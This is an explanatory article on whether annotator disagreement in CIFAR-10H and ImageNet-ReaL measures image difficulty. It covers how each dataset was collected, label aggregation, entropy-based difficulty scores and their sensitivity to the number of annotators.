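# Annotator disagreement in CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-ReaL as a measure of image difficulty

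## What annotator disagreement is and why it may mark difficult images

Annotator disagreement is how much people differ in the labels they choose for the same image. Researchers in image recognition, the branch of machine learning that builds programs to name what a picture shows, usually keep one "correct" label per test image and discard the disagreement. Two collections preserve it. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) introduced CIFAR-10H, which contains about fifty people's labels for every test image in the dataset CIFAR-10. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-ReaL, for which groups of five people judged possible labels for about half of the validation images in the much larger dataset ImageNet. With either collection, a researcher can sort images by how much people disagreed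 and compare how a program does on the images with the least and most disagreement.

### Classifiers, test sets and labels

An image classifier is a program that takes an image's pixels and outputs a probability for each class on a fixed list. With ten classes, it outputs ten numbers that add up to one. The class with the highest probability is the classifier's top prediction, and that probability is its confidence. In training, an algorithm runs the classifier on many labelled images and adjusts its internal settings to make the outputs fit the labels better, so nobody has to write rules by hand for telling a cat from a dog. The developers then run the classifier on a test set of images kept out of training. Its accuracy is the share of those images for which the top prediction matches the label.

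CIFAR-10 has ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Its test set contains 10,000 colour images, 1,000 per class, each 32 by 32 pixels, about the size of a computer icon. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, including school buses, feather boas and individual species of snake. Its 50,000 validation images, fifty per class, usually serve as the test set. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) says that accuracy on these images is still the most commonly reported number in the field. Both datasets assign each image one class, called its original label.

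Take an invented CIFAR-10 image of a small brown animal, facing the camera and badly blurred. Fifty annotators look at it. Thirty click on "cat" and twenty on "dog". The majority label, the class that most annotators chose, is cat. The human label distribution is the share of votes for each class, so 60% cat, 40% dog and nothing for the other eight classes. Suppose the original label is also cat. Written as probabilities, it becomes a one-hot label, which puts everything on one class. Two imaginary classifiers could respond to the image like this:

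| | Cat | Dog | Other eight classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot label | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Human label distribution | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Output of classifier A | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Output of classifier B | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.03 |

Both classifiers have cat as their top prediction, so both count as correct and have the same accuracy. Only the human label distribution shows that B's output, unlike A's, resembles what people see in the image. Peterson and colleagues show real examples from CIFAR-10 in which people and a strong classifier share the top answer, but the classifier assigns far too much or too little probability to that answer, or is wrong about which class comes second.

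Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, found that the majority label differs from the original label for only 0.8% of the CIFAR-10 test images. So the extra annotators mostly add information about the spread of opinion, and only occasionally produce a different majority label.

### Three meanings of "difficult"

The central idea behind using these votes is that images people disagree on are harder. It has some intuitive pull, and it is in use well beyond these two datasets. *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty* (2026), for instance, applies it to wildlife photographs that volunteers sort by species, on the expectation that volunteers will disagree more often about the difficult ones. But "harder" can mean any of these:

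- **Hard for people.** Many annotators give a wrong answer, or need a long look to give the right one.
- **Hard for models.** Classifiers get the image wrong, or their probabilities spread over several classes.
- **Lacking a single right answer.** The visible content supports more than one class, whoever does the labelling. Such an image is an ambiguous image.

The idea sounds obvious because the blurry animal may well have all three properties. Other images have only one.

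Some airplane images in CIFAR-10 are easy for people to label but hard for a model. In *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, Meng, van den Elzen and Vilanova (2025) trained a classifier that labeled about 90% of the test images correctly, then looked for images that were difficult for it but not for annotators. These included airplanes trailing a contrail, the white streak behind a jet. After inspecting the training images that the classifier treated as most similar, the researchers concluded that it had mistaken the contrail for a bird's neck or leg, or for the branch a bird perches on.

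An image can be hard for people even when it has exactly one right answer. One ImageNet photograph has the original label "Saharan horned viper". Volkov and colleagues traced it through a reverse image search to a wildlife biologist in Utah, and the snake turned out to be a sidewinder, an American species that looks nearly identical to non-experts. Votes from ordinary annotators would measure their knowledge of snakes, though a specialist could presumably identify the animal without hesitation.

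An image can have more than one correct label and still be easy to recognize. A sharp photograph of a portable computer fits both the "laptop" and "notebook" classes in ImageNet. Beyer and colleagues list this pair, along with "sunglass" and "sunglasses", among the classes that nobody can distinguish by looking at the images. An image can also have several correct labels because it shows several objects. More than three quarters of the images that show a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, each of which has its own ImageNet class. All four objects are easy to name, but the original label names only one of them.

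Volkov and colleagues relabelled ImageNet's validation images from scratch and found that 33.3% had several valid labels and another 3.8% had none. Their count is higher than earlier ones, partly because they began by labelling every object they could find.

Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, compared the CIFAR-10H votes with the top predictions of eight classifiers. On 5,044 of the 10,000 images, the annotators disagreed with each other while all eight classifiers gave the same answer, which was wrong for only 8 of those images. On another 255 images, the annotators were unanimous and the classifiers disagreed.

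These counts make the link look weaker than it is. With about fifty annotators per image, one careless click is enough to end unanimity, whereas eight classifiers have far fewer chances to differ. The proportions are more informative, because the classifiers divided on about 22% of the images that had divided the annotators and on about 7% of those that had not. The classifiers were therefore roughly three times as likely to disagree when people did, but they still agreed on most of the images that had divided people. The training data sometimes explains this. Meng and colleagues found images that were hard for people but easy for their classifier because the training set contained very similar pictures.

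An image can also look hard for a model because of a label error, where the classifier's prediction is right but is counted as a failure because the original label is wrong. Guo collected the 1,892 ImageNet validation images that all 66 classifiers in a set got wrong. Of those whose labels could be settled, 61% had a label error, compared with 11.1% of the whole validation set. Defining hard images by model failure therefore selects many mislabelled ones, which is a decent argument for asking people instead. The argument is incomplete because people who correctly reject a bad label can disagree about what should replace it.

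### Robustness, calibration and two kinds of uncertainty

Researchers sort images into easy and hard groups because they want to know more about a classifier than its accuracy.

Robustness is how well a model's accuracy holds up when the images change. The images may be corrupted, for example by noise or blur, or they may be adversarial, meaning that someone altered the pixels to cause a mistake. They may also come from a different source, such as photographs people took at home instead of pictures from the web. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024), corruptions at only the second of five severity levels cut accuracy on ImageNet by 27%. If an image already looks halfway between a cat and a dog, a smaller change would presumably be enough for a model to misclassify it, but this has to be measured.

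Calibration is the match between a classifier's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 900 of every 1,000 predictions it makes with 90% confidence are correct. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) give the example of a radiologist who sees 90% confidence on a malignant lesion and may then scrutinise the case less closely, which is a bad decision if such predictions are right only 70% of the time.

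The usual definition of calibration assumes that each image has one right label, which is a problem when annotators disagree. Suppose a hundred images like the blurry animal all have the original label cat, but annotators split 60 to 40 between cat and dog on each one. A classifier that gives cat a probability of 99% every time looks almost perfectly calibrated against the original labels, but far too confident against the annotators, 40% of whom chose dog. Tao and colleagues argue that the annotators' distribution is the proper target in such cases. That seems right for the blurry animal but is much less convincing for the snake, where the 40% may be mistaken.

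Researchers conventionally divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the image itself. If an animal is too blurry to identify as a cat or a dog, training a classifier on more pictures of pets won't resolve the ambiguity. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge that more training data could supply, as when a classifier has been trained on very few images of sidewinders.

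Many researchers treat annotator disagreement as a direct measure of aleatoric uncertainty. Mucsányi and colleagues do so for both CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-ReaL, scoring a classifier's aleatoric estimates by how well they follow the spread of human votes. This is reasonable if the annotators know the classes and still can't decide. But annotators may also disagree because they don't know the classes, which is a real possibility on ImageNet because it includes many animal species.

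The border between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is also less firm than their definitions suggest. A coin toss is the standard example of aleatoric uncertainty, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance. Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric therefore depends on what the analysis takes as given. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that extra measurements can reduce supposedly irreducible uncertainty. A sharper picture of the brown animal, for example, would probably resolve the disagreement about its label.

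Conversely, epistemic uncertainty can't always be reduced by collecting more of the same data. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some of it remains however much data of the same sort is added, yet disappears after a single observation of another sort. Researchers also use the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" in different ways, which *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) criticizes. The rough distinction is good enough for sorting test images, provided that uncertainty "in the image" means uncertainty in this image at this resolution.

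### What an average hides

Accuracy is an average over the whole test set, so it mostly reflects performance on the most common kind of image. Volkov and colleagues tested EVA-02, a large classifier trained with ImageNet labels, on the 48,114 validation images that show at least one ImageNet class. They counted a prediction as correct if it matched any of their new labels. EVA-02 scored 91.4% overall, with about 97% on the 43,964 images where the original label agreed with the new ones and about 34% on the remaining 4,150.

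Readers can't infer that second group from the 91.4% figure alone. A rival classifier that got 54% of the 4,150 images right, and did no better elsewhere, would raise the average by less than two points. This split is based on label errors rather than human disagreement, so it shows how little one group can affect the average but doesn't prove that models fail on the images people find hard.

Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, come closer to that claim. They measured an image's difficulty by how long people need to see it to recognize the object. Participants saw an image for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds, then picked the object from a list of fifty classes. The images came from ImageNet and from ObjectNet, a set of photographs that people took in their homes. By this measure, nearly 90% of a typical benchmark score comes from images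 that are easy for people. Most models were much less accurate on the images that people needed to see for longer, while laboratory participants given ten seconds remained nearly perfect.

The imbalance also makes overall accuracy a misleading measure of progress. In most of the model families that Mayo and colleagues tested, larger models lost less accuracy than smaller ones between ImageNet and ObjectNet on easy images, but hardly less on hard ones. The exception was CLIP, which is trained on images paired with text. Since easy images make up most of both datasets, overall accuracy would have shown the other families improving steadily.

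## How CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-ReaL were collected

How much annotators disagree about an image depends on the question they have to answer. CIFAR-10H's annotators had to pick one of ten classes for each image, while ImageNet-ReaL's annotators saw a short list of possible labels and judged each one separately. People can disagree about a photograph under one of these questions and agree completely under the other, so anyone sorting images by disagreement needs to know how the answers were collected.

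### CIFAR-10H: one choice out of ten

Peterson and colleagues built CIFAR-10H because they thought one-hot labels gave classifiers the wrong target. A one-hot label is accurate only if every other class has a probability of exactly zero, which is implausible for a picture like the blurry animal. They proposed using the human label distribution instead, so they needed many people's votes on every image.

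The researchers recruited 2,571 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. A session went like this:

1. The participant went through a practice phase.
2. An image appeared with the ten class names around it, and the participant clicked one of them. The instruction was to be as quick and accurate as possible, but there was no time limit.
3. The participant did this for 200 images, 20 from each class. The class names were in different positions for different participants, so a habit of clicking in one corner wouldn't favour any particular class.
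4. Every 20 trials, an obvious image came up as an attention check. The researchers removed anyone who scored below 75% on these checks.

A session took 15 minutes on average and paid $1.50, or about $6 an hour. Annotators spent less than five seconds per image on average.

CIFAR-10H excludes the 14 people who failed the attention checks. The other 2,557 people each labeled 200 images, for a total of 511,400 judgments. The 10,000 test images have between 47 and 63 judgments each, with an average of 51.

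The attention checks were fairly lenient: they appeared every 20 trials, so each participant saw about ten and could miss two without being excluded. This would catch someone who clicked at random, but not someone whose attention lapsed occasionally. If 1% of clicks were accidental errors, about 40% of clear images would have at least one wrong vote among 51. A single dissenting vote in CIFAR-10H is therefore weak evidence that an image is difficult.

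Participants had no way to say that they were unsure. Suppose fifty people look at a blurry animal and each thinks it is 60% likely to be a cat. All fifty could sensibly choose cat as their best guess, and the image would look easy. In practice, people resolve doubt differently, so shared doubt usually produces some spread in the labels. But a 60–40 split doesn't mean that the typical annotator was 60% sure.

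### Why Peterson and colleagues wanted small pictures

Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 because researchers were still developing leading classifiers on it and because its test set was small enough that they could collect many answers for every image.

The other reasons for choosing CIFAR-10 were that people would disagree more about its images. When images are sharp and the classes don't overlap, people make so few errors that a modest number of answers contains hardly any signal. CIFAR-10's images are only 32 by 32 pixels, so people make more errors on them. CIFAR-10 also has a number of images close to the border between two classes, whereas in some other datasets each image was picked as a good example of its class.

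Low resolution was one reason for choosing CIFAR-10 images, and it causes some of the disagreement in CIFAR-10H. It seems fair to compare annotators with a classifier that receives the same 32 by 32 pixels, but their disagreement doesn't show that the object itself is hard to recognize.

The public data are detailed enough to check some of these concerns. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists annotator IDs, individual labels, reaction times and trial numbers, along with the averaged soft label. A researcher could use them to exclude an erratic annotator, or to see whether people took longer to label the images they disagreed on.

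### ImageNet-ReaL: deciding which labels to ask about

ImageNet's 1,000 class names are too many to display around an image, so the original procedure was to search the web for pictures of a class and then ask people whether that class was present in each picture.

Beyer and colleagues argue that judging one label at a time lets wrong labels through, because a label can look plausible until a better one is next to it. One photograph has the original label "quill" but shows a feather boa, and another is labeled "passenger car" but shows a school bus. The researchers wanted annotators to see the competing labels together, so they needed a shortlist of labels for every image.

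For ImageNet-ReaL, researchers used classifiers to shortlist possible labels for each image. They started with 19 classifiers, which differed in design, in training method and in whether they had learned from data outside ImageNet. The shortlist always included the original label and each classifier's top prediction. To find other labels, the researchers took the 150,000 highest of the 50 million scores that each classifier produced across 50,000 images and 1,000 classes, an average of three per image. They did the same with the probabilities computed from the scores, then discarded any suggestion that had come up only once, from a single classifier. Because the cut-off applied to the whole dataset, a cluttered scene could get many suggestions and a plain one very few.

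This produced about 13 labels per image, which was too many for annotators to judge carefully. To find out which classifiers they could do without, the researchers needed some trustworthy answers, so five computer vision experts labelled 256 images. (The experts were the paper's own authors, according to Google Research's *Reassessed labels for the ILSVRC-2012 ("ImageNet") validation set*, the page that accompanies the data.) These answers allowed two measurements:

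- **Recall** is the share of the correct labels that the shortlist includes.
- **Precision** is the share of the shortlist that is correct.

Beyer and colleagues tested every subset of the 19 classifiers and chose the one with the highest precision among those with recall above 97%. It contained six classifiers and had a recall of 97.1%. Precision rose from 14.6% to 28.3%, and the average shortlist shrank to 7.4 labels. Most of the shortlisted labels were still wrong, and the annotators' job was to reject them.

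The recall figure is slightly too high because the experts worked from the suggestions of the 19 classifiers, so a correct label that none of the 19 had suggested could not count as missing. Volkov and colleagues found that 14.9% of the validation images have multiple labels in ReaL, less than half the share in their own labels. But their more exhaustive labelling explains part of that gap, so the gap doesn't measure ReaL's omissions.

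### Yes, no or maybe

Beyer and colleagues showed an image to human annotators only if at least one model disagreed with its original label. Annotators reviewed 24,889 images, and the other 25,111 kept their original labels.

When an image had more than eight proposed labels, the researchers divided the labels among several tasks using WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. This produced 37,988 tasks, each of which went to five people on a crowdsourcing platform.

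Annotators for ImageNet-ReaL saw one image at a time, with up to eight labels. For each label, they were asked to answer "yes" if at least 95% sure it was present, "no" if at least 95% sure it was absent, and "maybe" otherwise. An annotator who thought there was an 80% chance that an animal was a ladybug, for example, should have answered "maybe". Unlike a click in CIFAR-10H, a "maybe" coarsely records one person's doubt.

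Each proposed label got five answers, but not necessarily from the same five people for every label of an image. If an image's labels were split between two tasks, different groups may have done them. Differences between the answers for two labels could then be partly due to differences between the groups.

### From five answers to an accepted label

Beyer and colleagues needed a single decision on each proposed label. They could have gone with the majority, but some annotators are more careful than others. Instead they used a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979, which estimates how reliable each annotator is without being told the right answers. In outline:

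1. Make a provisional guess about which labels are correct, for example by majority vote.
2. Treating the guess as true, estimate how often each annotator says yes, no or maybe to correct labels, and how often to incorrect ones.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each label is correct, so that reliable annotators count for more.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

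The recalculation in the third step is ordinary probability theory. Each answer multiplies the odds that the label is correct by

P(this answer | label correct) / P(this answer | label incorrect)

where both probabilities are the annotator's own.

Suppose two careful annotators say yes to "school bus" and three careless ones say no. The careful annotators say yes to 90% of correct labels and 10% of incorrect ones, so each yes from them multiplies the odds that the label is correct by 9. The careless annotators say no to 40% of correct labels and 50% of incorrect ones, so each no from them multiplies the odds by only 0.8. If the odds start even, they end at 9 × 9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 to 1. The label has a 98% chance of being correct, even though most of the annotators rejected it.

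The Dawid-Skene method is a good way to clean up labels. On the images that the experts had labelled, it did better than majority voting, which reached a precision of 90.8% and a recall of 71.8%. But its output is nearly useless for measuring disagreement, because the method assumes that every label is either correct or incorrect and treats disagreement as error. In the example, it turns a 2–3 split into an estimated 98% probability that the bus is there, and a reader can't tell from that figure that the annotators were divided.

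The method also assumes that annotators make their mistakes independently. If most people mistake a sidewinder for a Saharan horned viper, they will all look reliable, and the method will accept the wrong label. Volkov and colleagues similarly criticize majority voting, which reduces random errors but not annotators' systematic biases.

Beyer and colleagues knew that animals were a problem. The original animal labels had drawn indirectly on expert websites, so whenever an image's original label was an animal, they counted that label as if a sixth annotator had voted for it. This probably helped on average, but it would have done harm in the case of the sidewinder, where the original label was wrong.

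Finally, the researchers set the minimum score for accepting a label. This left 57,553 accepted labels on 46,837 images. The other 3,163 images had no label, so the researchers left them out of the evaluation. (TensorFlow's catalogue gives the number as "about 3500".) Images that skipped human review kept their original label, so all 3,163 must have been among the 24,889 images that people reviewed, or about one in eight of them.

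Leaving out the images without labels makes sense for measuring accuracy, since there is nothing to compare a prediction with. Someone studying disagreement may want to include them, because some may have no label because the annotators couldn't agree on one. Others presumably show nothing on ImageNet's list of classes, and the annotators may have agreed about that.

### What ReaL accuracy showed

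Beyer and colleagues created ReaL to find out whether newer classifiers were getting better at recognizing what images show, or only at predicting ImageNet's original labels. They didn't design it to measure disagreement. Their measure, ReaL accuracy, is the share of the 46,837 images for which a classifier's top prediction is one of the accepted labels. If an image shows a desk and a monitor, either label counts as correct.

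"Are we done with ImageNet?" compared ReaL accuracy with accuracy on the original labels for a range of classifiers. Each extra percentage point of original accuracy was associated with 0.86 extra points of ReaL accuracy among the earlier, less accurate half of the classifiers, but only 0.51 among the more recent half. Noisy Student and BiT-L, two of the best classifiers, scored 88.4% and 87.6% on the original labels but 90.55% and 90.54% on the ReaL labels.

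Some weakening was inevitable. The original labels are among the accepted ReaL labels 90.02% of the time, so a classifier that reproduced every original label would have 100% original accuracy but only 90.02% ReaL accuracy. Noisy Student and BiT-L had already exceeded 90.02% on ReaL, so if their original accuracy kept rising towards 100%, their ReaL accuracy would eventually have to fall.

Beyer and colleagues also argue that the best classifiers had learned quirks of ImageNet's labelling procedure. Their example is the "desktop computer" class, whose images usually also show a monitor and a keyboard. Picking one of the accepted labels at random would match the original label on 29.9% of these images, whereas the classifier Noisy Student matched it on 71.1%.

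This is suggestive, but it has a more benign explanation, since a classifier or a person who named the most prominent object would also beat random picking.

Newer results fit the original argument fairly well. Volkov and colleagues applied the ReaL accuracy measure to their own set of labels. EVA-02, trained on ImageNet's labels, gained 0.05 points over its score on the original labels. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, gained 5.1 points, from 72.5% to 77.6%. This difference is what we would expect if models trained on ImageNet's labels pick up the labels' quirks, since better labels should then help other models most.

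Beyer and colleagues report that about 29% of the re-annotated images either show several objects or belong to a class with a synonym. People looked at only half of the validation set, so this is roughly 7,200 images. That is in line with Volkov and colleagues' figure of 14.9% of the whole validation set.

In a follow-up study, Beyer and colleagues showed people predictions that counted as mistakes and asked whether they were actually wrong. They found that ReaL had removed more than half of the original labelling mistakes. But for fine-grained classes, such as similar animal species, the new labels were only about as good as the old ones, and people often couldn't decide whether a prediction was wrong.

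### A choice between classes or the presence of each one

| | CIFAR-10H | ImageNet-ReaL |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which of these ten classes is it? | Is this label present in the image? |
| Possible answers | One class | Yes, no or maybe, for each proposed label |
| Number of answers | 47 to 63 per image, 51 on average | Five per proposed label |
| Images that people judged | All 10,000 test images | 24,889 of the 50,000 validation images |
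| What is released | Every answer, annotator IDs, reaction times, averaged soft labels | Accepted labels, Dawid-Skene scores, every answer, annotator IDs, the experts' answers |

The most important difference is the question annotators were asked. CIFAR-10H's annotators had to choose one label per image, while ReaL's could accept several. If annotators had to choose between "laptop" and "notebook" for a sharp photograph of a portable computer, they might split evenly, and one of the easiest images in ImageNet would look like one of the hardest. With ReaL's question, they could say yes to both labels and agree completely.

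Annotators can also disagree more when they judge each label separately than when they choose one class. If a photograph showed a pier and a speck on the horizon that might be a speedboat, annotators choosing one class would all choose "pier", while those judging each label separately would agree about the pier but disagree about the speedboat.

Each CIFAR-10H annotator chose one class per image, so the vote shares for an image always add up to one. ReaL annotators answered yes or no for each label separately, so three labels for the same image can each get five yeses, or none. These answers have to be converted to get a distribution over classes, and there is more than one way to do that.

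The main file in the ImageNet-ReaL release, `real.json`, contains only the accepted labels for each image. Measuring disagreement requires `raters.npz`, which has the individual yes, no and maybe answers. Google Research's example for loading ReaL through TensorFlow uses only the image, the original label and the accepted labels, so users can easily miss the individual answers.

The number of accepted labels in ImageNet-ReaL is a poor substitute for a measure of annotator disagreement. If an image has one accepted label, all five annotators may have said yes to it, or they may have been split. Annotators were not asked about half of the dataset at all. An image with four accepted labels probably shows four things, all of which may be clear. The number of accepted labels therefore reflects how cluttered an image is more than how hard it is.

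### Other image sets with several annotators

Two other datasets come up regularly alongside these. Both have far fewer answers per image than CIFAR-10H.

CIFAR-10N comes from *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2022). Three people labeled each of the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, rather than the test images. The researchers wanted realistic mistakes for research on training with bad labels, so they deliberately kept quality control light. They didn't check answers against the original labels, and rejected only workers whose answers followed a fixed pattern.

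Individual answers differed from the original label about 18% of the time, and the majority of three answers differed 9% of the time. Guo found that the majority in CIFAR-10H differs from the original label for only 0.8% of images. More votes per image must explain part of that gap, and the attention checks may explain some of the rest.

All three annotators agreed on 60% of the CIFAR-10N images, but agreement among three people is weak evidence that an image is unambiguous. If 60% of all possible annotators would call a blurry animal a cat and 40% would call it a dog, three of them would all agree by chance 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³). Six would agree about 5% of the time, and 51 practically never. CIFAR-10N can be used to identify training images that are probably contentious, but not to rank them finely, and it has no labels for the test set.

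ImageNet-16H comes from *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022), a study of how to combine human and machine judgments. The researchers took 1,200 ImageNet photographs from 16 everyday classes, such as bear, oven and bicycle, and distorted each at four strengths to make 4,800 images. They had 145 people classify 200 images each and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Every image has at least six answers.

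(Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models*, give "approximately four to six" answers per image for both ImageNet-16H and CIFAR-N, the collection that includes CIFAR-10N. For CIFAR-10N, the three that Wei and colleagues describe is the number to use.)

ImageNet-16H is useful because the researchers controlled part of the difficulty. It includes mildly and badly distorted versions of the same photograph, so a user can check whether a disagreement score rises with the distortion. People's accuracy fell as the distortion increased, and they were more often right when they said they were confident.

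However, distortion affects people and classifiers differently. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2025) reused the mildest and strongest distortion levels to test five classifiers that had been trained on distorted images. People did better than the classifiers at the mildest level, but most of the classifiers did better than people at the strongest.

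## Turning annotators' answers into a difficulty score

To sort images from easy to hard, a researcher has to reduce all the answers for an image to one number. This is fairly simple for CIFAR-10H, where each annotator chose one class per image, but harder for ImageNet-ReaL, where an annotator could say yes to several labels or to none. In both cases, the result depends partly on how many people answered and how often they clicked the wrong answer by accident.

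### Four scores for the same votes

Write p(c) for the share of an image's annotators who chose class c, and K for the number of classes. The usual scores are as follows ("minority share" and "mismatch share" are just convenient names):

| Score | Formula | What makes an image difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Minority share | 1 − the largest p(c) | Many people reject the most popular class |
| Mismatch share | 1 − p(original label) | Many people reject the dataset's own label |
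| Entropy | −Σ p(c) ln p(c) | Votes spread out over the classes |
| Normalised entropy | Entropy / ln K | The same, on a scale from 0 to 1 |

Suppose 51 annotators label an image, and 40 choose cat, 8 choose dog and 3 choose deer. Eleven choose a class other than the most popular one, so the minority share is 11/51, or 0.216. The mismatch share is also 0.216 if the original label is cat, but it is 43/51, or 0.843, if the original label is dog.

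The shares used to calculate entropy are 0.784, 0.157 and 0.059. Multiplying each share by minus its natural logarithm gives 0.1905, 0.2906 and 0.1667, which add up to about 0.648 nats. Dividing by ln 10, or 2.303, gives a normalised entropy of 0.281.

The quantity −ln p(c) measures how surprising a vote for class c is, and it is large when few people chose that class. Entropy is the average surprise over all the votes. Raising e to the power of the entropy converts it to an effective number of classes, which is easier to interpret. Here the result is 1.9, so the votes are almost as spread out as an even split between two classes.

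The scores can rank images differently, as these invented examples with 51 votes show:

| Votes | Minority share | Mismatch share | Entropy (nats) | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 51 for the original label | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 51 for one other class | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 for the original label, 1 for another | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.097 | 0.042 |
| 40 for the original label, 8 and 3 for two others | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.648 | 0.281 |
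| 40 for the original label, 11 scattered over all nine others | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.984 | 0.427 |
| 26 for the original label, 25 for one other | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.693 | 0.301 |

When all annotators give an image the same label and it differs from the original one, the mismatch share is at its maximum and the other scores are zero. If 51 people all see a dog in a picture labelled "cat", the picture is probably easy and the label is probably wrong. The mismatch share is therefore good for finding label errors, but it doesn't really measure disagreement. It equals the minority share whenever the majority label matches the original one, as it does for about 99% of CIFAR-10H images. The remaining images still matter because many of them end up at the very top of a ranking by mismatch share.

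In the last two rows of the table, the 26–25 image is much harder by minority share, but the image with eleven scattered votes is harder by entropy, because a vote adds more to entropy when few people chose that class. This is a weakness of entropy for finding ambiguous images. When 25 people independently choose the same alternative, something in the picture probably suggests it, whereas scattered votes could easily be careless clicks. The problem also affects images with few dissenters. Three dissenting votes out of 51 give an entropy of 0.224 nats if they all go to one class, but 0.288 if they go to three different classes.

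Entropy is still a common choice. Singh and Pakrashi use the normalised version, which divides entropy by ln K, where K is the number of classes. The CIFAR-10H average on this scale is 0.075. Normalising doesn't change the order of the images within a dataset, but it can mislead people who compare datasets. The same 40–8–3 split of votes has a normalised entropy of 0.281 with ten classes but only 0.094 with ImageNet's 1,000.

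### Why the number of annotators matters

The entropy is 0.097 nats when one of 51 annotators disagrees with the rest, but 0.500 nats when one of five does, which is about as high as when ten of 51 disagree. A researcher who chose a cut-off of, say, 0.3 nats on CIFAR-10H and then applied it to a dataset with five votes per image would therefore classify every image with any disagreement as hard.

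Five votes also give a very coarse scale. If five people each choose one class, the votes can divide in only seven ways, from 5–0 to five different answers, so entropy has only seven possible values:

| Division of five votes | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 4–1 | 0.500 |
| 3–2 | 0.673 |
| 3–1–1 | 0.950 |
| 2–2–1 | 1.055 |
| 2–1–1–1 | 1.332 |
| 1–1–1–1–1 | 1.609 |

Thousands of images will share the same score, and the difference between a score of zero and the next score up may be due to one annotator's mistaken click.

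Small samples also make contested images look less contested on average. If all possible annotators would split 60 to 40 between cat and dog on the blurry animal, the entropy of their answers is 0.673 nats. Samples of five people have an average entropy of about 0.556, because some are lopsided or unanimous by chance. With 51 people, the average is about 0.663.

Normalising doesn't fix any of this, since ln K depends on the number of classes and not on the number of annotators. With 1,000 classes and five single-choice votes, the normalised entropy can't exceed 0.233 even if all five people give different answers, whereas in CIFAR-10H it can get very close to 1.

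### ImageNet ReaL-H

These examples assume that each person chooses one class, which ReaL's annotators didn't do. In *PLEX*, Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022) converted ReaL's answers into soft labels, which they called ImageNet ReaL-H. They were testing how reliable large pretrained models are, and wanted a bigger dataset with label uncertainty because their models already scored above 99% on CIFAR-10's original labels.

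Tran and colleagues averaged the raw answers for each image that people had reviewed, following "the same averaging procedure as for CIFAR-10H". They gave a one-hot label to images that nobody had reviewed because the classifiers' proposed labels all matched the original one. They note that this amounts to assuming that every annotator would have agreed.

In CIFAR-10H, averaging means counting the clicks on each class and dividing by the number of annotators. The method is less clear for ReaL-H, because ReaL's raw answers are yes, no or maybe for each proposed label. The Plex paper doesn't specify whether a "maybe" counts as a yes, half a yes or nothing, or how the shares for different labels come to add up to one. Anyone using ReaL-H scores would need to check the code that produced them, or rebuild the soft labels from the raw answers with a stated rule.

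The choice of rule makes a difference. Suppose five annotators judge three proposed labels for a photograph of an office:

| Label | Yes | Maybe | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Monitor | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mouse | 1 | 2 | 2 |

If only yeses count, the shares are 5/11 for the desk, 5/11 for the monitor and 1/11 for the mouse, and the entropy is 0.935 nats. If a maybe counts as half a yes, the shares become 5/12, 5/12 and 2/12, and the entropy rises to 1.028 nats.

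Neither number is a good measure of disagreement. If the mouse were left out, all five annotators would have given identical answers, but the entropy would still be 0.693 nats. Any method that forces the shares to add up to one has this problem, because it treats "desk and monitor" as "desk or monitor". A high entropy in ReaL-H can therefore mean that people disagreed, that the picture shows several things, or that two classes are synonyms.

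To measure disagreement, a researcher could instead score each label separately by the spread of its yes, no and maybe answers. The desk and the monitor would then score zero, and the mouse would score 1.055 nats, the highest value that five answers of three kinds can produce. To get one number per image, the researcher would have to combine these scores, perhaps by taking the highest or the average. But with the average, proposing extra labels that are obviously wrong would make an image look easier.

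The one-hot rule also gives a score of zero to 25,111 images that no annotator reviewed, just over half of the dataset. A zero in ReaL-H can therefore mean either that annotators agreed or that nobody asked them. Annotators would probably have agreed on most of these images, but agreement between classifiers is weak evidence of agreement between people, as Singh and Pakrashi's counts for CIFAR-10H showed. Researchers who care about human disagreement should probably leave out the unreviewed images, or at least report them separately.

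Reviewed images can also pose a problem. If every annotator says no to every proposed label, a rule that averages the yeses gives no distribution. The Plex paper doesn't mention this case.

### Slips and real doubt

People sometimes click on the wrong class even when they know the right one. Suppose that every image is perfectly clear and every annotator slips 2% of the time, independently of everyone else. The chance that all the votes for an image agree is 0.98 multiplied by itself once for each annotator:

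- With 51 annotators, 0.98⁵¹ ≈ 0.36, so about 36% of the images are unanimous.
- With five annotators, 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90, so about 90% are unanimous.

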